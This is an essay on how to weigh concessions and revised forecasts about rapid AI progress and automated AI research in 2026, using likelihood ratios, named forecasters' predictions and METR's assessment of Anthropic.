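- The heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 a day of internal coding agents to over $7,000 in one summer.
- Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.
- METR had found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, mostly because of AI.

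Anyone can check the mathematics. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence, because both companies benefit from looking productive and because spending seven times as much on agents doesn't necessarily produce seven times as much research.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. He still holds this view and considers models "worse than humans at almost everything", but he now concedes that they may not need those abilities to automate AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a training method works, and it can find out by trying many of them. His change of mind is therefore evidence for this argument about AI research, not for the claim that models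 have gained the missing abilities.

On 19 November, the defence news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). According to its headline and subheading, experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year, because AI was speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. A reader who repeats such a headline leaves out who had been wrong and in which direction. An expert who had expected superintelligence in 2100 and one who had expected it in 2029 could both say "I was seriously wrong" and now name 2027, but only the first would be conceding anything to those who had expected it soon.

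Some of the most prominent revisions that month came from people who already expected very fast progress. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would outdo the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that he and his co-forecasters all put this milestone in 2027. They openly acknowledged their surprise. Even under their most aggressive model, an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now inferred had less than a 4% chance. But when people who already expected fast progress come to expect it even sooner, the likelihood ratio is low, so their reasons matter more than the fact that they revised their forecasts.

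Readers can judge Ajeya Cotra's concession without guessing at her motives, because she had published a forecast with a number, a date and a range. Cotra, who tried to broker the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano and now works at METR, had not been a sceptic. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. At the time, the best measured model managed about five hours. By early March a new one had reached about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she conceded before the data required it.

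### Partial concessions

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court considered a confession that was only partly against the speaker's interest. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot of a rented car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted his own part and said the drugs belonged to Williamson. The court ruled that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker. A person may admit one thing to make the rest more believable.

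The philosopher Dan Williams conceded in November 2026 that AI had progressed rapidly, that people who expect superintelligence soon are right about the direction, and that they had forecast capabilities better than many of their critics. He still thinks that AI will probably improve itself more slowly than they expect, that its abilities will be more uneven and that it will change society more gradually. His concessions are good evidence that someone sympathetic to scepticism finds the progress undeniable. They may make readers trust him more, but they do not make his remaining doubts more likely to be right.

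Nor do they move the odds of imminent superintelligence by a factor of 8. Suppose an onlooker gives that claim a 20% chance. Progress must be rapid if the claim is true, and has a 60% chance of being rapid if it is false. If a critic grants only that progress is rapid, with the same probabilities as before, the likelihood ratio for imminent superintelligence is:

0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 1.5

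The onlooker should go from 20% to about 28%. Most of the concession's force goes into the claim that the critic actually granted.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, and they see a widening gap between tasks whose results can be checked and open-ended ones. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, had already predicted that the economic effects would take decades. That argument never depended on slow technical progress, so their granting fast progress is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. They also take automated AI research seriously, which is a larger concession, although they don't assume that it would end in superintelligence.

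A partial concession can also make a dispute easier to settle. If both sides accept that AI is improving quickly, they will both expect new benchmark records, so another record will not show which side is right. Williams and the people he criticises would do better to bet on an economic measure, such as the share of office work that companies hand over to AI by 2029.

### Optimists whose forecasts for 2025 failed

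Of the dated forecasts for 2025 that *2025 in AI predictions* graded, most had overestimated AI. Some are harder to defend than others.

| Forecast | Result | Could a defender dispute the miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Aidan McLau: 60% that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem | No | No |
| Victor Taelin: his company would build AGI, defined as proving theorems with a proof assistant as competently as he does | No | Hardly, since he had defined the term |
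| A pseudonymous forecaster: 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test | A high score of 37.2% | No |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: AI writing 90% of the code within three to six months | No, "in the relevant sense" | Yes, because he did not say whose code or how to count it |
| Brundage: AI dangerous enough to cause a very serious incident | Probably not | Yes, because an ability could exist without causing an incident |

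Even at Anthropic, by the company's own account in Wiblin, Claude was writing about 80% of the code in mid-2026, still below Amodei's figure many months after his deadline.

The list is not a representative sample of optimists, just as a handful of converts is not a representative sample of sceptics. As the compiler acknowledged, people who publish bold predictions about the next year mostly expect something impressive to happen. Todd's review found that the errors were mostly from expecting too little. Both findings can be true if the loudest people expected too much and the more cautious ones too little.

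A missed deadline is also limited evidence against a forecaster's general view. McLau's 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. If a sceptic had given the same event 2%, its failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.98, or about 0.41, and would lower an undecided onlooker's confidence in McLau's view from 50% to 29%. But OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so McLau's 2025 date was wrong by less than that of a sceptic who expected such a result decades later. If the two views had also given 60% and 2% for a solution by any AI in 2026, that success would have a likelihood ratio of 30, and the two results together would raise the onlooker's confidence to about 92%.

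A forecast can fail without the forecaster admitting it. Musk, for example, predicted superhuman AI for 2025 and later made similar predictions for 2026 and 2027. Moving the date without discussing the earlier miss concedes nothing and gives others no reason to trust the new date more than the old one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo did better when they announced that progress was well behind the pace of their own *AI 2027* scenario. Enthusiasts have good reason to overlook such a shortfall, so the admission deserved more weight than their later upward revision, which was in their own favour. But both estimates came with figures that readers could check, and those who do don't need to rely much on either ratio.

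Sceptics can set the same example. In 2023 Jessica Taylor published a puzzle asking for a 20-word sequence with certain repeated words. She guessed that by 2025 models might solve it but would probably still fail a similar puzzle that people find easy. She later graded this prediction false and wrote that she had "underestimated LLM progress, especially from reasoning models". The puzzle is minor, but she had named the condition two years earlier, and nobody had to look for a sceptic who had changed their mind.

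### Shared information

If three critics concede independently, and each concession has a likelihood ratio of 8, the combined ratio is 8³ = 512. If all three concede because they read the same report and believed it, their concessions add no evidence beyond the report itself. Suppose METR would have published such a report with probability 0.9 if AI were greatly speeding up AI research, and 0.3 if it were not. The ratio for the report and all three concessions is then 3, which raises an onlooker's probability of a great speedup from 50% to 75%, whereas three independent concessions would raise it to 99.8%.

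This objection applies strongly to November 2026. Lifland and colleagues named METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single source of their update. Patel and Williams also cited it, and Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. None of them could examine most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

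Some readers tested a shared source against other information. Cotra calculated how much AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers to double the company's overall progress. Computing power also contributes to progress, so she estimated that research would have to go two to three times as fast. Research needs both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she put the figure at about 10. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported about 12.

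Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, made a concession in the other direction. He had written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, then decided he had been too quick. He calculated that a sevenfold speed-up, less than the staff reported, would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. His figures roughly fit a rule that making everyone m times as fast is worth as much as having m² times as many people, so at seven times the speed, one researcher in 49 could do the work of all of them. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which by the same rule implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

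Tadepalli also thought that Anthropic had probably increased the computing power it uses for experiments, which could explain much of the acceleration. He added that METR had studied only AI research, so its report could not show whether automating that research would soon produce AI that outdoes experts in every field. This last point is the strongest, because it holds even if METR's estimate is right. The difference between 12 and 1.3 shows how much such self-reports depend on the question.

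Not every recent concession had the same source. Karpathy changed his mind almost a year before METR's report, and Patel's argument from mathematics doesn't depend on it. Someone counting concessions should group them by their main source and count each group as roughly one concession.

### Social pressure and fashion

Social pressure makes false concessions more likely. If the people around a critic have all shortened their forecasts, he may do the same to avoid looking foolish. Suppose pressure raises his chance of conceding from 0.4 to 0.6 when the claim is true and from 0.05 to 0.2 when it is false. The likelihood ratio then falls from 8 to 3. Pressure can also discourage concessions, since a critic with a sceptical audience may lose readers by conceding. The best protection is to ask for reasons that others can check. Patel published his and answered objections to them, including one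 from a reader who used AI at work every day and said that Patel's account was "not what I am seeing at all".

Fashion is harder to rule out. Wiblin says that moods about AI have swung up and down since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". In October 2025 much of the industry was gloomy, and many people considered GPT-5 a flop. By December the mood had reversed. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at a similar pace since late 2024, and GPT-5 was on its trend. The gloom may therefore have been as much a fashion as the enthusiasm. If so, some of the people who changed their minds in December were just returning to a view that fit the trend.

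Tadepalli called the updates of November 2026 "suspiciously asymmetric". A forecaster who expects the next report to shorten his timeline should shorten it now, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that something has gone wrong. Forecasters may be following one another, or they may have been reacting too slowly, which is how Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, saw many of the updates. He asked whether people had really needed METR's staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying, but he also worried that some were now overreacting. By the likelihood ratios above, waiting for METR was reasonable, because the companies would probably have claimed rapid progress whether or not it was happening.

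For claims about what AI can already do, slow reaction is the better explanation, since the trend was visible before the mood changed. The case is much weaker for superintelligence in 2027, because those forecasts rely on a few months of data from one company and an untested extrapolation.

Stories about converts leave out people like Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a slower path. In 2025 he gave about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years. In late November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, which suggests that his view had changed very little. Patel (2026) reports in the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about 20% to an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. If it happens, that will favour Kokotajlo's view by a ratio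 of at least 2.5, and if it doesn't, that will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6. Because both men gave their probabilities in advance, their forecasts can be scored without either of them conceding.
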